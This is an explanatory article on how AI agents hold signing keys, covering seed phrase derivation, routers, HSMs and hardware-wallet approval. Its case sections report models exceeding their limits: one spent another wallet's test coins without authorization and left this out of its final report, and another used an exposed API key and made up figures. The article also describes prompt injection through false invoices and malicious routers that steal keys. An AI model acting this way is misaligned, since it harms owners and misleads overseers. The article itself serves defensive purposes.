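# Key custody for AI agents: isolated hardware, threshold signing and the danger of handing over a seed phrase

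## What an agent needs in order to sign

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions and other programs carry them out. If those actions include paying, trading or publishing software, the agent needs digital signatures. Key custody is the decision about where to keep the secret used to make those signatures and who, or what, may use it. Most documented cases come from cryptocurrency, where a signature moves money without a bank that could question the order. Outside finance, the same kind of signature marks a software release as genuine or logs an administrator in to a server.

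### Key pairs and signatures

Signing starts with a key pair. The private key is a very large secret number, usually picked at random. The public key is a value that software computes from the private key and that the owner can show to anyone. In the elliptic-curve schemes common on blockchains, the calculation is Q = [d]G, where d is the private key, Q the public key, G a fixed public point on a curve, and [d]G means G added to itself d times. A computer does this in an instant, but nobody has a practical method for computing d from Q. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard, warns that a large quantum computer could break the schemes it covers.

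To sign a message, software typically condenses it into a short digest and combines the digest with the private key. Anyone who has the message, the signature and the public key can then check that the three match. A successful check shows that the message has not changed since it was signed and that the signer had use of the private key, but not who the signer was. NIST therefore requires separate assurance of identity, such as a certificate that binds a name to a public key. Without it, anybody could generate a key pair and sign under any name. NIST's standard also covers key pairs that a trusted party generates for the owner. That party knows the private key too and could produce signatures as valid as the owner's, so the owner has to trust it not to impersonate them.

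Public blockchains do without the certificate. As *The Agent Economy* (2026) points out, anyone who generates a key pair can create an identity on the network and start signing transactions, with no identity document. On Ethereum, a widely used public blockchain, the address of an ordinary account is the last 20 bytes of a hash of its public key, and *Ethereum accounts*, a page of the project's documentation, describes such an account as controlled by "anyone with the private keys". The coins never leave the shared ledger. What the owner has is the number that moves them. (Smart accounts, whose own programs decide which signatures to accept, are an exception.)

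The network accepts any valid signature made with an account's private key, whoever makes it. In June 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, an internal OpenAI research model needed test coins for a programming task on Sepolia, a practice version of Ethereum, and could not get them from the usual free sources. It wrote a script that computed accounts from publicly known seed phrases, the lists of 12 to 24 words from which software can recompute all of a wallet's private keys. One account held enough coins, and the model spent from it. The transaction succeeded, and the network charged the account its fees.

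### Why a mistaken transfer usually stands

A signed Ethereum transaction goes out to the whole network and waits in a pool until a validator, one of the computers that confirm transactions, puts it into a block. The block is later "finalized", after which only an attack on the network costing many billions of dollars could change it, according to *Transactions*, another page of the Ethereum documentation. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *What To Know About Cryptocurrency*, credit card companies have a process for disputing a purchase, but a buyer can usually get a cryptocurrency payment back only if the recipient returns it.

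A card company keeps its customers' accounts, so it can post a correcting entry after a complaint. On a blockchain, the correction would be a new transfer out of the recipient's account, signed with the recipient's key. It therefore depends on the recipient's cooperation, which a thief will not give.

Any safeguard against a bad payment has to stop it before the network confirms it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 studies, systems and standards, compares a blockchain transaction with a routine web request such as a weather lookup. A wrong forecast does little harm and the program can ask again, but a wrong transaction can cause a permanent loss.

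### The parts of an agent

The language model takes in text and produces text, and cannot open a file or transfer cryptocurrency on its own. At each step it works from the text in its context window, which holds the owner's instructions, the conversation so far, documents and the results of earlier actions. Tools are functions that a surrounding program lets the model call, such as searching the web, reading mail or sending a payment. Memory is text that the program saves in one session and puts back into the context window in a later one. The host machine is the computer that runs the program, with its files, settings and installed packages.

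*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on the security of model access, describes the cycle an agent runs through. The program calls the model with a list of available tools, the model returns a tool call (a structured request naming a function and its arguments), and the program executes it and sends the result back to the model for the next round. If somebody tampers with the tool call on the way, the program executes the tampered version. The model often runs on another company's servers, in which case the contents of the context window leave the host every round.

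*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) defines a financial agent by its capacity to initiate or shape a transaction under delegated authority, which makes the model's intelligence less important than one might expect. A simple script with access to a wallet can meet this definition, but a highly autonomous customer-service bot that cannot create obligations does not.

### One payment, from instruction to block

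Suppose a small company tells its agent to pay a hosting invoice of 200 USDC, a token whose issuer aims to keep it worth one US dollar. The agent finds the invoice in the company's mailbox and reads the payment address from it. Anyone who can email the company can already alter the request without breaking into anything, by sending a false address or adding a line that says the supplier has moved and the agent must pay for the whole year today. If the agent obeys that line as an instruction, even though it arrived as data, the attack is a prompt injection.

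The program now sends the context window to the model. Many agents do this through a router, a service that offers several model providers behind one address. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* explains, the router ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the provider, so it handles the prompt, the response and every tool input and output in readable form. If a private key or seed phrase is anywhere in the context window, both the router's operator and the model's provider can read it. The router can also replace a payment address in the model's answer, because the agent cannot tell the provider's answer from a substitute. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues found malicious routers in the wild that can manipulate tool calls or steal secrets.

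The model can also get a request wrong when no one is trying to manipulate it. *Using MCP with Web3* (Delaroche, 2025), written for Google Cloud, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to swap 500 dollars for the token UNI. The agent might sell UNI instead of buying it, set the wrong tolerance for price movement, or buy the wrong UNI token.

Wallet software turns the tool call into a proposed transaction, with fields for the sender, the recipient, the amount, the fee limits and a counter called the nonce, which prevents the network from executing the same signed transaction twice. For a token payment, the recipient field holds the address of the token's program, and the payee and amount are in a data field, written as hexadecimal digits. The example in *Transactions* ends in 3b0559f4, which is 990,206,452 in decimal. That is about 990 tokens if the token is divisible into millionths,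 but about 990 million if it has no decimals. Approving such data without decoding it is called blind signing.

The next component is the signer, which computes the signature. In the simplest setup, it is a few lines of code on the host that read the private key from a settings file, which any other program with the same permissions can also read. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists ways hostile code can reach the host, including packages with names misspelt to resemble popular ones, hijacked maintainer accounts and malicious updates to legitimate packages. Such code could copy the key, or change the payee just before the signer signs.

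The signature covers the payee and the amount, so changing even one digit of either makes it invalid. Outsiders can still see the pending transaction. Algithami describes traders who place orders around someone else's pending exchange to profit from the price movement, though a plain transfer of 200 USDC gives them little opportunity to do so. After a validator includes the transaction in a block and the block becomes final, a careful agent checks the ledger to confirm that the right amount reached the right address.

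| Stage | Where someone could read a secret | Where someone could alter the request |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and invoice | The chat, if the owner pastes a key into it; saved memory | The invoice, a web page, saved memory |
| Call to the model | Router, model provider, their logs | Router, model provider; the model's own error |
| Proposed transaction | Files and working memory of the host | Wallet software, other code on the host |
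| Signing | The signer, and the host if the signer runs there | The connection to the signer |
| Network | Nowhere: the transaction carries no private key | Nowhere, without invalidating the signature |

### Holding a key and holding signing authority

Moving the private key from the host to a separate signer removes most of the entries in the middle column of that table. It does not protect against the false invoice, because even a well-isolated signer will sign a payment to the wrong address if the agent requests it and no rule forbids it.

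Holding a key is different from holding signing authority. Whoever holds a key can compute signatures anywhere, at any time, without help. Whoever holds signing authority can obtain valid signatures, but may have to ask a signer that keeps the key. Algithami treats both a private key and signing capability as a "bearer asset", controlled by whoever has it and not revocable in the way a permission is. That is right for a key but too strong for access to a separate signer, because the signer's owner can refuse a request or close the connection. An intruder who never copied the key then can't obtain any more signatures.

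Products divide these roles differently. *Signing and authorization models*, from the wallet vendor Circle's documentation, separates initiating a transaction from authorizing its signing, and both from where the key is stored. In Circle's developer-controlled wallets, the customer's server authorizes signing with a credential called the entity secret. This credential is separate from the wallet's private key but deserves the same care, because a thief who has it may not need the key.

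An agent can also work without signing authority. In what Delaroche calls the transaction-crafter model, the agent prepares an unsigned transaction and hands it to the owner's wallet, which displays it and signs only after the owner approves. Delaroche considers this fundamentally more secure for most uses. However, the owner must review every payment, and the protection depends on how carefully they read the screen. In the alternative he describes, the agent's host keeps a key for the agent, and the owner sends that account a limited sum for the agent to spend. In December 2025, most cryptocurrency servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, had weaker safeguards than either model and worked only after the user had configured them with a private key. Delaroche would give a self-hosted agent a key only for tests.

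*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) disputes the claim, sometimes made by vendors, that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. It argues that a wallet lets the agent transact without human approval, but the operators can still shut down the model or the machines it relies on. Shutting down the model stops its requests, but anyone who has already copied the key can still sign with it.

### Four questions and four kinds of failure

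Custody designs have very different parts, but the same four questions apply to all of them.

1. Can anyone copy the key? A copy leaves no mark on the original, so an owner may learn of it only when money moves.
2. What can one signature do? It may pay a single invoice, empty the account, or give another account lasting permission to withdraw.
3. Who can take the authority back, and does that require moving the funds or only changing a setting?
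4. What happens if someone loses a part, such as a device, a password or a supplier? The obvious remedy is a spare copy of the key, which makes the answer to the question about copying worse.

Signing setups fail in four ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another. The simplest is a leaked key. Anyone who takes the key from a context window, a router's log or a file on the host can then sign without the agent.

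An outsider can also manipulate the agent, for example with a false invoice. The key stays where it was, but the signer produces a valid signature on a payment the owner never wanted. A limit on payees or amounts might prevent this, but hiding the key better would not.

The agent can also exceed its permission by its own judgment, without an attacker, as one did on Sepolia. Grigera Naón (2026) reported for Fortune, in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, that the model had no authorization to collect or spend the coins. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes OpenAI's account, in which the model checked 362 addresses, considered whether using the funds was ethical, decided that they were "effectively abandoned", and left the matter out of its final report. OpenAI found out on September 25, three months later. The coins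 were practically worthless and the seed phrase was public, so the case is weak evidence of how often a model would do this with real money, but it does show a model substituting its own estimate of harm for the owner's consent. Better custody by OpenAI would not have helped, because the company had given the model no funded wallet and so had no key to guard. It responded with safeguards against live internet access in such tasks.

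Finally, a provider may be hacked or disappear. Gong describes an agent that depends on a model, a data source and a wallet operator, each of which may depend on other companies. A hack of the wallet operator can give a stranger signing authority, and its bankruptcy can leave nobody able to sign. *Crypto Asset Custody Basics*, a US bulletin for retail investors, warns that customers may lose access to their assets if a custodian is hacked, shuts down or goes bankrupt, and the FTC adds that there is probably no one who can step in to recover the funds.

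## Why a seed phrase should not be given to an agent

A seed phrase gives an agent access to far more than one account, and the owner cannot revoke that access. Both problems come from the way wallet software turns the words into keys. An owner who does not want to depend on a wallet provider can share the phrase in a minute by copying its 12 or 24 words into a settings file or a chat. The agent can then use the wallet on every network it covers.

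### From random bits to twelve words

Most wallets, including those for Ethereum and many other networks, follow three standards that began as Bitcoin Improvement Proposals (BIPs), the Bitcoin project's public design documents. *BIP 39* (Palatinus, Rusnak and colleagues, 2013) defined the seed phrase, which is easier to write down and remember than raw binary or hexadecimal digits.

Palatinus and colleagues specify that the software starts with 128 to 256 random bits. For a 12-word phrase, it runs 128 random bits through SHA-256 (a standard function that condenses any data into a 256-bit digest) and adds the first 4 bits of the digest to the end of the random bits as a checksum. It then splits the resulting 132 bits into 12 groups of 11. Each group has 2,048 possible values, and each value corresponds to one word on the standard's list. A 24-word phrase works the same way, with 256 random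 bits and 8 checksum bits.

The checksum catches most copying errors, because only one in 16 random sequences of 12 listed words passes it. It also helps an attacker who has seen the first eleven words, because only 128 words could be the twelfth. Guessing a whole phrase is hopeless, since there are about 3.4 × 10^38 valid ones. The owner is therefore safe as long as the software picked the bits at random and nobody else sees the words.

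The software then applies key stretching, a repeated calculation that slows down guessing. According to Bitcoin Wiki's *BIP 0039*, it combines the phrase with an optional passphrase and repeats a hash calculation 2,048 times to produce a 512-bit number called the seed. That is few rounds by current standards. *TENET* (2026), a security study of mini apps in the messaging service Telegram, cites a recommendation of 210,000 rounds for this type of hash from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The low number hardly matters for a random phrase, which nobody will guess anyway, but it lets a thief who already has the words try many passphrases quickly, so a short one is at risk.

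Changing the passphrase after a leak does not secure the existing accounts, because a different passphrase produces a different seed and so a different set of accounts. The coins stay in the old accounts, and anyone with the seed phrase and the old passphrase can still spend them.

### From one seed to many accounts

*BIP 32* describes how software derives a tree of keys from the seed. The software hashes the seed to produce a master private key and a second number, the chain code. It then uses the master key, the chain code and an index number to compute a child key with its own chain code, and it can repeat this step for that child. Each key can have about 4.3 billion children.

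BIP-44, the third standard, fixes the order of the levels so that different wallet programs find the same accounts. Documentation from BSV Blockchain gives the path m/44'/0'/0'/0/0 for the first receiving address of a Bitcoin wallet. The m stands for the master key and 44 for the standard. The remaining numbers identify the currency (0 for Bitcoin, 60 for Ethereum), the account, the branch (incoming payments or change) and the individual address. An apostrophe marks a "hardened" step, which differs from a normal one as explained below.

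The calculation uses only the words, the passphrase if there is one, and numbers that anyone can look up. Anyone with the words can repeat it offline on another computer, without access to the owner's wallet. It also produces the keys to accounts the owner has not opened yet. If the owner gives an agent the phrase today and opens a savings account from the same wallet next year, the agent will already be able to calculate that account's key.

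### How one child key can expose its parent

An owner who knows this may decide to export a single private key from the wallet and give the agent only that. It is much safer than giving it the phrase, but there is a lesser-known trap. The formula in *BIP 32* for a child key is

child key = a + parent key (mod n)

where n is a fixed public number and "mod n" means keeping only the remainder after division by n. The number a comes from a hash. For a normal child, the inputs to that hash are the parent's public key, the parent's chain code and the child's index, none of which is a private key.

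The designers chose this on purpose, because multiplying both sides by the public point G gives a matching formula for public keys, in which the child's public key is [a]G plus the parent's public key. A web shop can therefore keep the parent's public key and chain code (together called the extended public key) on its server and generate a new payment address for each customer without storing any private key there. Gutoski and Stebila, in *Hierarchical deterministic Bitcoin wallets that tolerate key leakage* (2015), mention Internet retail, audits, and a treasurer who allocates funds among departments as uses.

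But anyone who has the extended public key can compute a. If they also get hold of one normal child's private key, they can subtract:

parent key = child key − a (mod n)

For example, suppose n is 101, the parent key is 37 and a is 80. The parent key plus a is 117, and subtracting n gives the child key, 16. Someone who knows the child key and a can compute 16 − 80 = −64, then add n to get the parent key, 37. Real keys have up to 78 decimal digits, but the subtraction is no harder for a computer.

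Gutoski and Stebila report that an attacker could easily recover the master private key in this way from every wallet of the type that existed when they wrote, and they propose a design that tolerates such leaks. The standard warns about the problem, but readers can miss it. In 2014, a contributor who goes by harding proposed clearer wording in *BIP32* after first taking the warning to mean that the parent private key was still secure.

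A hardened step prevents the subtraction because its hash takes the parent's private key as an input, so the extended public key is not enough to compute a. In a BIP-44 path, the first three steps are hardened and the last two are normal. Someone with one address's private key and the account's extended public key can therefore work back up two levels to the account's private key and spend from every address below it. They can't get any higher, so other currencies and other BIP-44 accounts stay safe.

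This is less reassuring for Ethereum users, because many Ethereum wallets number accounts in the last position of the path, which is a normal step. "Account 1" and "Account 2" are then children of the same parent. Suppose an owner keeps their savings in Account 1, exports the key of Account 2 for an agent, and has pasted the parent's extended public key into a bookkeeping program. Anyone who obtains both the agent's key and the bookkeeping record can take the savings.

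| What someone has | What they can spend |
|---|---|
| The phrase, plus the passphrase if there is one | Everything in the wallet, on every network, including accounts opened later |
| The extended public key of one account | Nothing, but they can see its addresses and balances |
| The private key of one address | Whatever is at that address |
| An account's extended public key and the private key of one of its addresses | Everything in that BIP-44 account |

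### Why the owner cannot take a phrase back

A bank can issue an employee a card with a monthly limit and an expiry date, and cancel it when the employee leaves. A seed phrase has no limit or expiry date, and it can't be cancelled. Whoever has the words can send any amount in the wallet to anyone at any time. The owner could tell the agent never to spend more than 50 dollars, but that instruction is only text in the agent's context window, and the network would still accept a signed payment of 50,000.

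A valid signature does not show who made it. An owner who finds an unexplained payment therefore has to work out from the logs of the agent and its host whether the payment came from the agent, a thief, or a business partner with an old copy of the phrase. If a thief made it from their own computer, those logs have no record of it.

Changing the wallet's password does not help, because the password usually protects the copy of the keys on one device, and a thief can enter the phrase into another program without it. *TENET* describes a Telegram wallet that stored the phrase in readable form on the user's device, where it could be used to reset the account and bypass the password completely. Deleting the phrase from the chat does not help either, because copies may remain in the agent's saved memory, in backups and in the logs of every company that handled the conversation.

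The only real remedy is to generate a new phrase where the agent cannot read it and move everything to the new accounts before someone with a copy of the old one does. Coins are easy to send, but tokens on each network need their own transactions, and funds in a lending or staking program may have a waiting period before withdrawal. If the old account has the right to change a program on the blockchain, the owner has to transfer that right too. Replacing a server login or software-signing key similarly means replacing the public key on every machine that trusts the old one.

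A thief who already has the key can obstruct the owner's attempt to move the funds. *Who Swept My ETH?* (2026) measures attacks that use EIP-7702, an Ethereum feature that lets an ordinary account take on the code of a program. The attacker's code forwards any ether (Ethereum's own currency) that arrives in the account to an address the attacker chose. Nineteen addresses received more than 86 percent of the stolen ether, so a few operators may be behind most of the thefts. The owner usually needs ether in the account to pay the network fee for moving tokens out, and that ether may be gone as soon as it arrives. It therefore makes sense to move the funds as soon as a leak seems likely, without waiting for proof.

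### How keys get away from agents

In February 2026 Owockibot, an AI agent with its own wallet, published that wallet's keys, and about $2,100 was lost. The agent leaked the keys in its own output, which a stronger password or a better-protected host would not have prevented. One case doesn't show how often this happens, and people make the same mistake. COIN TURK reports that Brian Guan, co-founder of the web application Unlonely, made a code repository public on GitHub, forgetting that it contained his private keys. By his own account, someone took $40,000 within two minutes. An agent that posts messages and publishes code all day has many more chances to leak a key than Guan had, though it is hard to say whether it is more likely to do so each time.

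An agent can also give the key to a service that asks for it. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) describes how a language model, asked for code to buy tokens on the Solana-based market pump.fun, recommended a malicious service that required the user's private key in each request. According to the paper, the request was so specific that no legitimate service could fulfill it, which left the malicious one as the plausible answer. Legitimate services never ask for a private key, because the user can sign on their own machine and send only the signature. An experienced developer would recognize the demand as a warning sign, but a model that has just recommended the service may well miss it, and could comply if the seed phrase is in its context window.

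A seed phrase can also leak through the routers that pass an agent's requests to a model provider. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers from Taobao, Xianyu and shops hosted by Shopify, and 400 free ones from public communities. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a long summary of the study, the researchers opened an account with each router, ran a coding agent through it in an isolated environment, executed whatever tool calls came back and recorded the effects. They also planted bait in the traffic, including credentials for Amazon's cloud service and the private key of an Ethereum account with a small balance.

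One paid router and eight free ones, about 2 percent of the sample, altered tool calls to make the agent run malicious code. Two of the nine hid this behavior under most conditions, so a short trial might not have revealed it. Seventeen of the free routers led to someone using the planted cloud credentials, and one free router emptied the Ethereum account, taking less than $50.

The one theft found among 428 routers shows that at least one router operator reads private keys in transit and spends the money, but a single case is too few to estimate a rate for any group of routers. The count includes only thefts that the researchers could see. An operator who copied the key and did nothing with it, or who was waiting for a larger balance, would have looked honest. The sample also comes from the cheap end of the market. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, most of the routers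 came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the free ones relied largely on two open-source templates. The study did not cover enterprise services, so its figures are weak evidence about large commercial routers.

Even an honest router operator may pass traffic on to a dishonest one, because routers can form chains and the user chooses only the first. Liu and colleagues set up weakly protected relays as decoys, and 440 of other people's coding sessions soon ran through them, with 99 credentials visible. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking its user for approval.

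Keeping the phrase in a file instead of the chat protects it only partly. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* notes that a coding agent's tool calls have the same authority as the developer whose machine they run on. If the developer's account can open the file, so can a command that a router has altered. The agent may also open the file while looking for an unrelated setting, and its next request will then send the phrase to the router.

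### A model that used a phrase nobody gave it

The OpenAI research model that spent another account's test coins in June 2026 had access to a seed phrase because developers had made it public. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) dates OpenAI's report to October 15. The model was working on a prototype for cryptocurrency trading and could choose how to complete the task. It was still in internal training at the time, according to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*.

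Because the seed phrase was public, the model needed no password or access to the owner's device. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* reports that the model used the account's private key to publish a program on the test network, but moved no coins to another wallet. The ledger entry for the program looks the same as if the owner had published it.

OpenAI discovered the spending only after expanding its internal monitoring in September, according to The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet*. The account's owner has not been identified, and the published report withholds the amount, the address and the phrase. Most people who run an agent do not have OpenAI's monitoring and would have had to rely on the model's final summary, which was incomplete.

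The case is weaker evidence about delegation than the headlines suggest. The model did not take a phrase it had been given for one purpose and use it for another, so the case does not show how an agent treats a secret that its owner has given it.

OpenAI has reported at least one similar case. In September 2026, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior. In one of them, according to The Paypers, a model used an exposed API key (a password for software services) without authorization and then made up figures that it could not retrieve. OpenAI cautioned that its disclosures do not show how often such behavior occurs. Still, two documented cases are reason enough for an owner not to leave a seed phrase on a machine where an agent works, even if the agent's instructions never mention it. An agent short of money or access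 may find the phrase and decide that using it is fine.

### The case for a small separate wallet

The best argument against all this caution is that the agent does not need the owner's seed phrase. The owner can create a new wallet for it, put in only as much as they can afford to lose, and let the agent keep the key. If the key leaks, the owner loses the balance and creates another wallet. This setup needs no special hardware and no provider that could go bankrupt.

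Letting an agent hold the key to its own wallet is sensible for small sums. Suppose an agent spends about 20 dollars a week on weather data, at a few cents per request. A wallet with 50 dollars in it covers the work, and setting up a more elaborate signer would take time worth more to the owner than the 50 dollars a thief could steal. Delaroche would let a self-hosted agent keep a key only for tests, which seems too strict when the agent has so little money. A small budget might have prevented the Sepolia incident, because the model looked for a funded account only after it had failed to get free test coins, but the money would not have made the model more likely to ask for permission.

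The new wallet needs a new phrase, generated from fresh random bits. In many wallet programs, the button that adds an account derives it from the owner's existing phrase, so the result is not a separate wallet. If the agent's software requires that phrase instead of a single key, the agent gets control of every account derived from it. If the owner exports only the new account's key, the subtraction problem described above remains.

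The owner should also refill the wallet by hand. The most they can lose is the balance at the time of the theft plus whatever arrives before they notice. If the wallet holds 50 dollars and has no automatic refills, that is 50 dollars. If a script tops it up to 50 dollars every day and nobody checks it for 30 days, a thief can take about 1,500 dollars.

### When the small wallet is no longer small

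If an agent sells a service, the balance in its disposable wallet tends to grow, and the wallet ends up holding the company's revenue unless someone regularly moves the money to another account. Customers may also save the agent's address and keep paying it after the owner has replaced the wallet. Anyone who copied the old key can take those payments.

Owners who run many agents can underestimate how much money a single leak puts at risk. If fifty agents each have a wallet holding 200 dollars, all the wallets come from one seed phrase, and that phrase is in a settings file on each host, a leak from any one host puts the full 10,000 dollars at risk.

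Token approvals are harder to notice because they do not appear in the balance. Most Ethereum tokens let an account authorize another address to withdraw up to a stated amount. To avoid frequent refills, an owner might let the agent's address withdraw up to 20,000 dollars' worth of tokens from the main account. The agent's wallet still shows 50 dollars, but its key now controls 20,050. Replacing the agent's wallet does not end this exposure, because the old address stays approved until the main account cancels the approval. The agent can also grant approvals itself, for example to an exchange program. If such an approval is unlimited, the program can take later deposits too, so a flaw in the program could cost the owner every refill even if the agent's key never leaks.

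Keeping a small balance in a wallet does not limit the possible loss if its key also carries administrative rights. An account with 5 dollars in it may have the right to replace the code of a program that holds customers' deposits, or to create new units of a token. A key that signs software has no balance to reduce, yet someone who copies it can make a malicious update look genuine to every user who trusts the signature.

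## Keeping the key in a dedicated device

The usual precaution for keys that sign software or carry administrative rights, and for any wallet the owner cannot afford to lose, is a device that signs internally and does not release the private key. The agent sends the device a transaction or a file's digest and gets a signature back.

### Four kinds of device

A hardware security module (HSM) is a dedicated device that stores keys and signs on request without releasing them. It is typically a card in a server or a box in a data center. Several programs can share one, each with its own login and permissions.

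Few people who run an agent need to buy a hardware security module (HSM), because cloud companies rent out access to them. In a cloud key service, the provider runs the HSMs and the customer's software sends signing requests over the network. The customer has to trust the provider to configure the hardware properly and to keep the customer's account open.

Many laptops and servers contain a security chip, such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), that can create a key and bind it to that machine. These chips work well for server logins but are less useful for cryptocurrency, because Bitcoin and ordinary Ethereum accounts use an elliptic curve that most of the chips do not support.

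A hardware wallet is a pocket-sized device with a secure chip, a screen and a button or touchscreen. *Agent Payments with Ledger* (2026) describes agent payments built around such a wallet, and claims that no transaction executes without a physical confirmation and that software cannot bypass this step. Unlike an HSM, which can process requests from programs continuously, a hardware wallet normally needs a person to confirm.

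A key file on disk is the cheap alternative to all four. In an August 2026 incident report, OpenAI describes a model that found and used signing-key material left by earlier activity, which is a good reason not to keep such files on machines where agents work.

### Setting up a signer that works unattended

Suppose the company with the hosting invoice wants its agent to pay suppliers without asking each time. An administrator should generate the key inside the HSM or cloud key service. If ordinary software generates the key and then imports it, a copy may survive in a temporary file or backup, where the device cannot erase it.

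The administrator then marks the key as non-exportable. On HSMs that use PKCS #11, a common programming interface, this takes two settings. Turning on "sensitive" stops the device from revealing the key in readable form, and turning off "extractable" also stops it from releasing an encrypted copy. If the administrator sets only "sensitive", someone with permission to export encrypted keys and decrypt data may still be able to read the signing key. They could export it encrypted under a second key, then have the device decrypt the result as ordinary data. This works unless the device forbids using the second key for both operations.

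The agent's credential should therefore allow it only to sign with this one key, not to create or delete keys, make backups or change permissions. A credential that expires after an hour is better than a permanent password, although an intruder who stays on the host can collect each new one.

The device or service should log every use of the key in a place where the agent's credential cannot alter the record. Cloud key services often receive only the digest of a transaction, so their logs may show when a credential was used to request a signature but not who the payment was for. The company can add a small program, separate from the agent, that decodes each transaction, records the payee and amount, and computes the digest itself.

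Backups need as much care as the original key. An HSM can typically send a second HSM an encrypted copy that only that device can decrypt, so the key is never readable outside the hardware. A key bound to a TPM usually has no backup, so the owner can instead create a separate key on a second machine and register both public keys wherever the agent needs access.

Most hardware wallets display a seed phrase during setup for the owner to write down. The owner should keep the words on paper in a safe and enter them only into another hardware wallet. Typing them into the agent's host, or photographing them with a phone that uploads its pictures, removes most of the benefit of the device.

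### What FIPS 140-3 certification covers

Sellers of HSMs and cloud key services often advertise certification under FIPS 140-3, a US federal standard for cryptographic modules. These modules are the hardware or software that stores keys and performs operations such as signing. As NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) explains, an accredited laboratory tests the module against the standard's requirements, and a joint US and Canadian program reviews the report and issues the certificate. US federal agencies must use validated modules when they protect sensitive information with cryptography, while private companies can choose whether to use them.

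FIPS 140-3 has four levels and 11 requirement areas, which according to NIST include physical security, authentication, self-tests and managing sensitive values such as keys. SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, a vendor's guide, associates Level 2 with tamper evidence and Level 3 with tamper resistance. Level 1 has no physical security requirement, and a software library on an ordinary computer can qualify. A buyer who sees only "FIPS 140-3 validated" therefore doesn't know whether the key will be in separate hardware.

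*What Is FIPS 140-3?*, by the HSM vendor Entrust, notes that a validation covers a defined module and its boundary and does not automatically extend to the system around it. The agent, its credential and the program that builds the transaction are normally outside that boundary.

NIST still supports buying and using modules validated under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, for existing systems, so an older certificate is not necessarily a warning sign. NIST set September 21, 2026 as the date for moving those validations to a historical list.

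### What a thief can do with the agent's credential

The device protects the key from being copied, but it doesn't protect the credential that the agent uses to request signatures. Suppose a malicious package on the agent's host copies that credential at 2 a.m. and the company notices at 9 a.m. For those seven hours, the thief can have the device sign anything the credential permits. One signature may be enough to empty the account, so the company could lose as much money that night as if the key itself had been stolen.

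After 9 a.m., the company can disable the credential and keep the account, since the thief never had the key. It can issue a new credential to a clean host while customers continue to pay the same address. If the thief had copied the key, the company would have to abandon the account. The device's log also shows roughly how many signatures the thief obtained, whereas it would not include signatures made with a copied key.

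Disabling the credential does not cancel signatures the thief has already collected. An ordinary Ethereum transaction has no expiry date. If the account's next transaction number is 41, the thief can request signed payments numbered 41 to 60 and keep some of them until a customer's deposit arrives. They stay valid until the account uses those numbers, so the company should send 20 harmless transactions of its own before accepting more money. Signed software is harder to deal with, because a malicious update signed before the credential was disabled may still pass as genuine.

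The company can reduce the damage with a spending limit that the device or the account enforces.

### Requiring a person to press a button

A stolen credential is much less useful if every signature also needs a physical confirmation. In July 2026 Ledger, a Paris-based maker of hardware wallets, launched a set of tools for agents built on this principle. SiliconANGLE's *Ledger launches Agent Stack to keep AI agents away from crypto keys* (2026) describes a design in which agents propose, humans approve and the device enforces.

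According to Ledger's documentation for the command-line program in Agent Stack, an agent can check balances and past transactions without the device. To make a transfer, the agent gives the program a recipient and an amount. The program shows these with the estimated fee, and the owner approves or rejects the transaction on the device. In a June preview post, Ledger (2026) said that a compromised agent can ask for a signature but cannot get one without the user.

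MoonPay, a cryptocurrency payments company, had already added support for Ledger devices to its agent software in March. According to MoonPay (2026), the owner connects the device by USB and must use it to approve every swap and every transfer within or between networks. The agent can switch between blockchains without manual steps, so the owner's only regular task is approving transactions. Both companies are describing their own products, and Ledger calls its command-line program an early experimental tool.

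A hardware wallet does not guarantee that every signature requires a press on the device. Ledger's *Configuring a signer*, which covers a separate program for accounts with several owners, lists two modes that sign in software, one using a seed phrase and the other using a secret text string and a number. Ledger reserves these modes for tests and automation and warns against using them with real funds. Ledger's *Building agent workflows* advises that an agent should propose real transactions and never have direct access to a seed phrase that controls real money.

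Requiring a physical confirmation also does not protect every other secret on the host. Ledger's toolkit includes the Ledger Key Ring, which encrypts files. Ledger's documentation says that after setup the key ring can decrypt them without the device. It needs a password if the owner set one, but other software running under the same user account may be able to read that password. The key ring is therefore an exception to Ledger's claim, reported by SiliconANGLE, that nobody can move funds or reach secrets without a physical confirmation, even on a compromised host.

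### How many approvals can one person read?

The main drawback of requiring a button press is the time it takes the owner, perhaps 30 seconds to read the recipient and amount, compare them with an invoice and approve.

| The agent's activity | Approvals per day | Time spent approving |
|---|---|---|
| A few supplier invoices | 5 | 2.5 minutes |
| 500 small data purchases a week | 71 | 36 minutes |
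| One trade every five minutes | 288 | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| One payment a minute | 1,440 | 12 hours |
| One payment every ten seconds | 8,640 | 72 hours |

Five approvals a day are easy to manage, and pressing a button on the device is probably the best way to approve supplier invoices. For the agent that buys 20 dollars of weather data a week, at 4 cents per request, approvals would take the owner more than half an hour a day to protect less than 3 dollars. At one payment every ten seconds, the company would need nine people approving payments for eight hours each, without breaks. Long before payments reached that rate, the owner would start pressing the button without reading the screen.

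Timing is also a problem. A sample swap quote in Ledger's documentation is valid for 30 seconds, so an owner who is away will miss it. For remote agents, Ledger offers Agent Intent, a queue in which proposals wait until the owner reviews them. The queue suits a weekly purchase, but Ledger's examples also include an agent that drafts a trade when the price of ether falls by 10 percent in a day. By the time the owner sees that proposal, the price may have recovered or fallen further.

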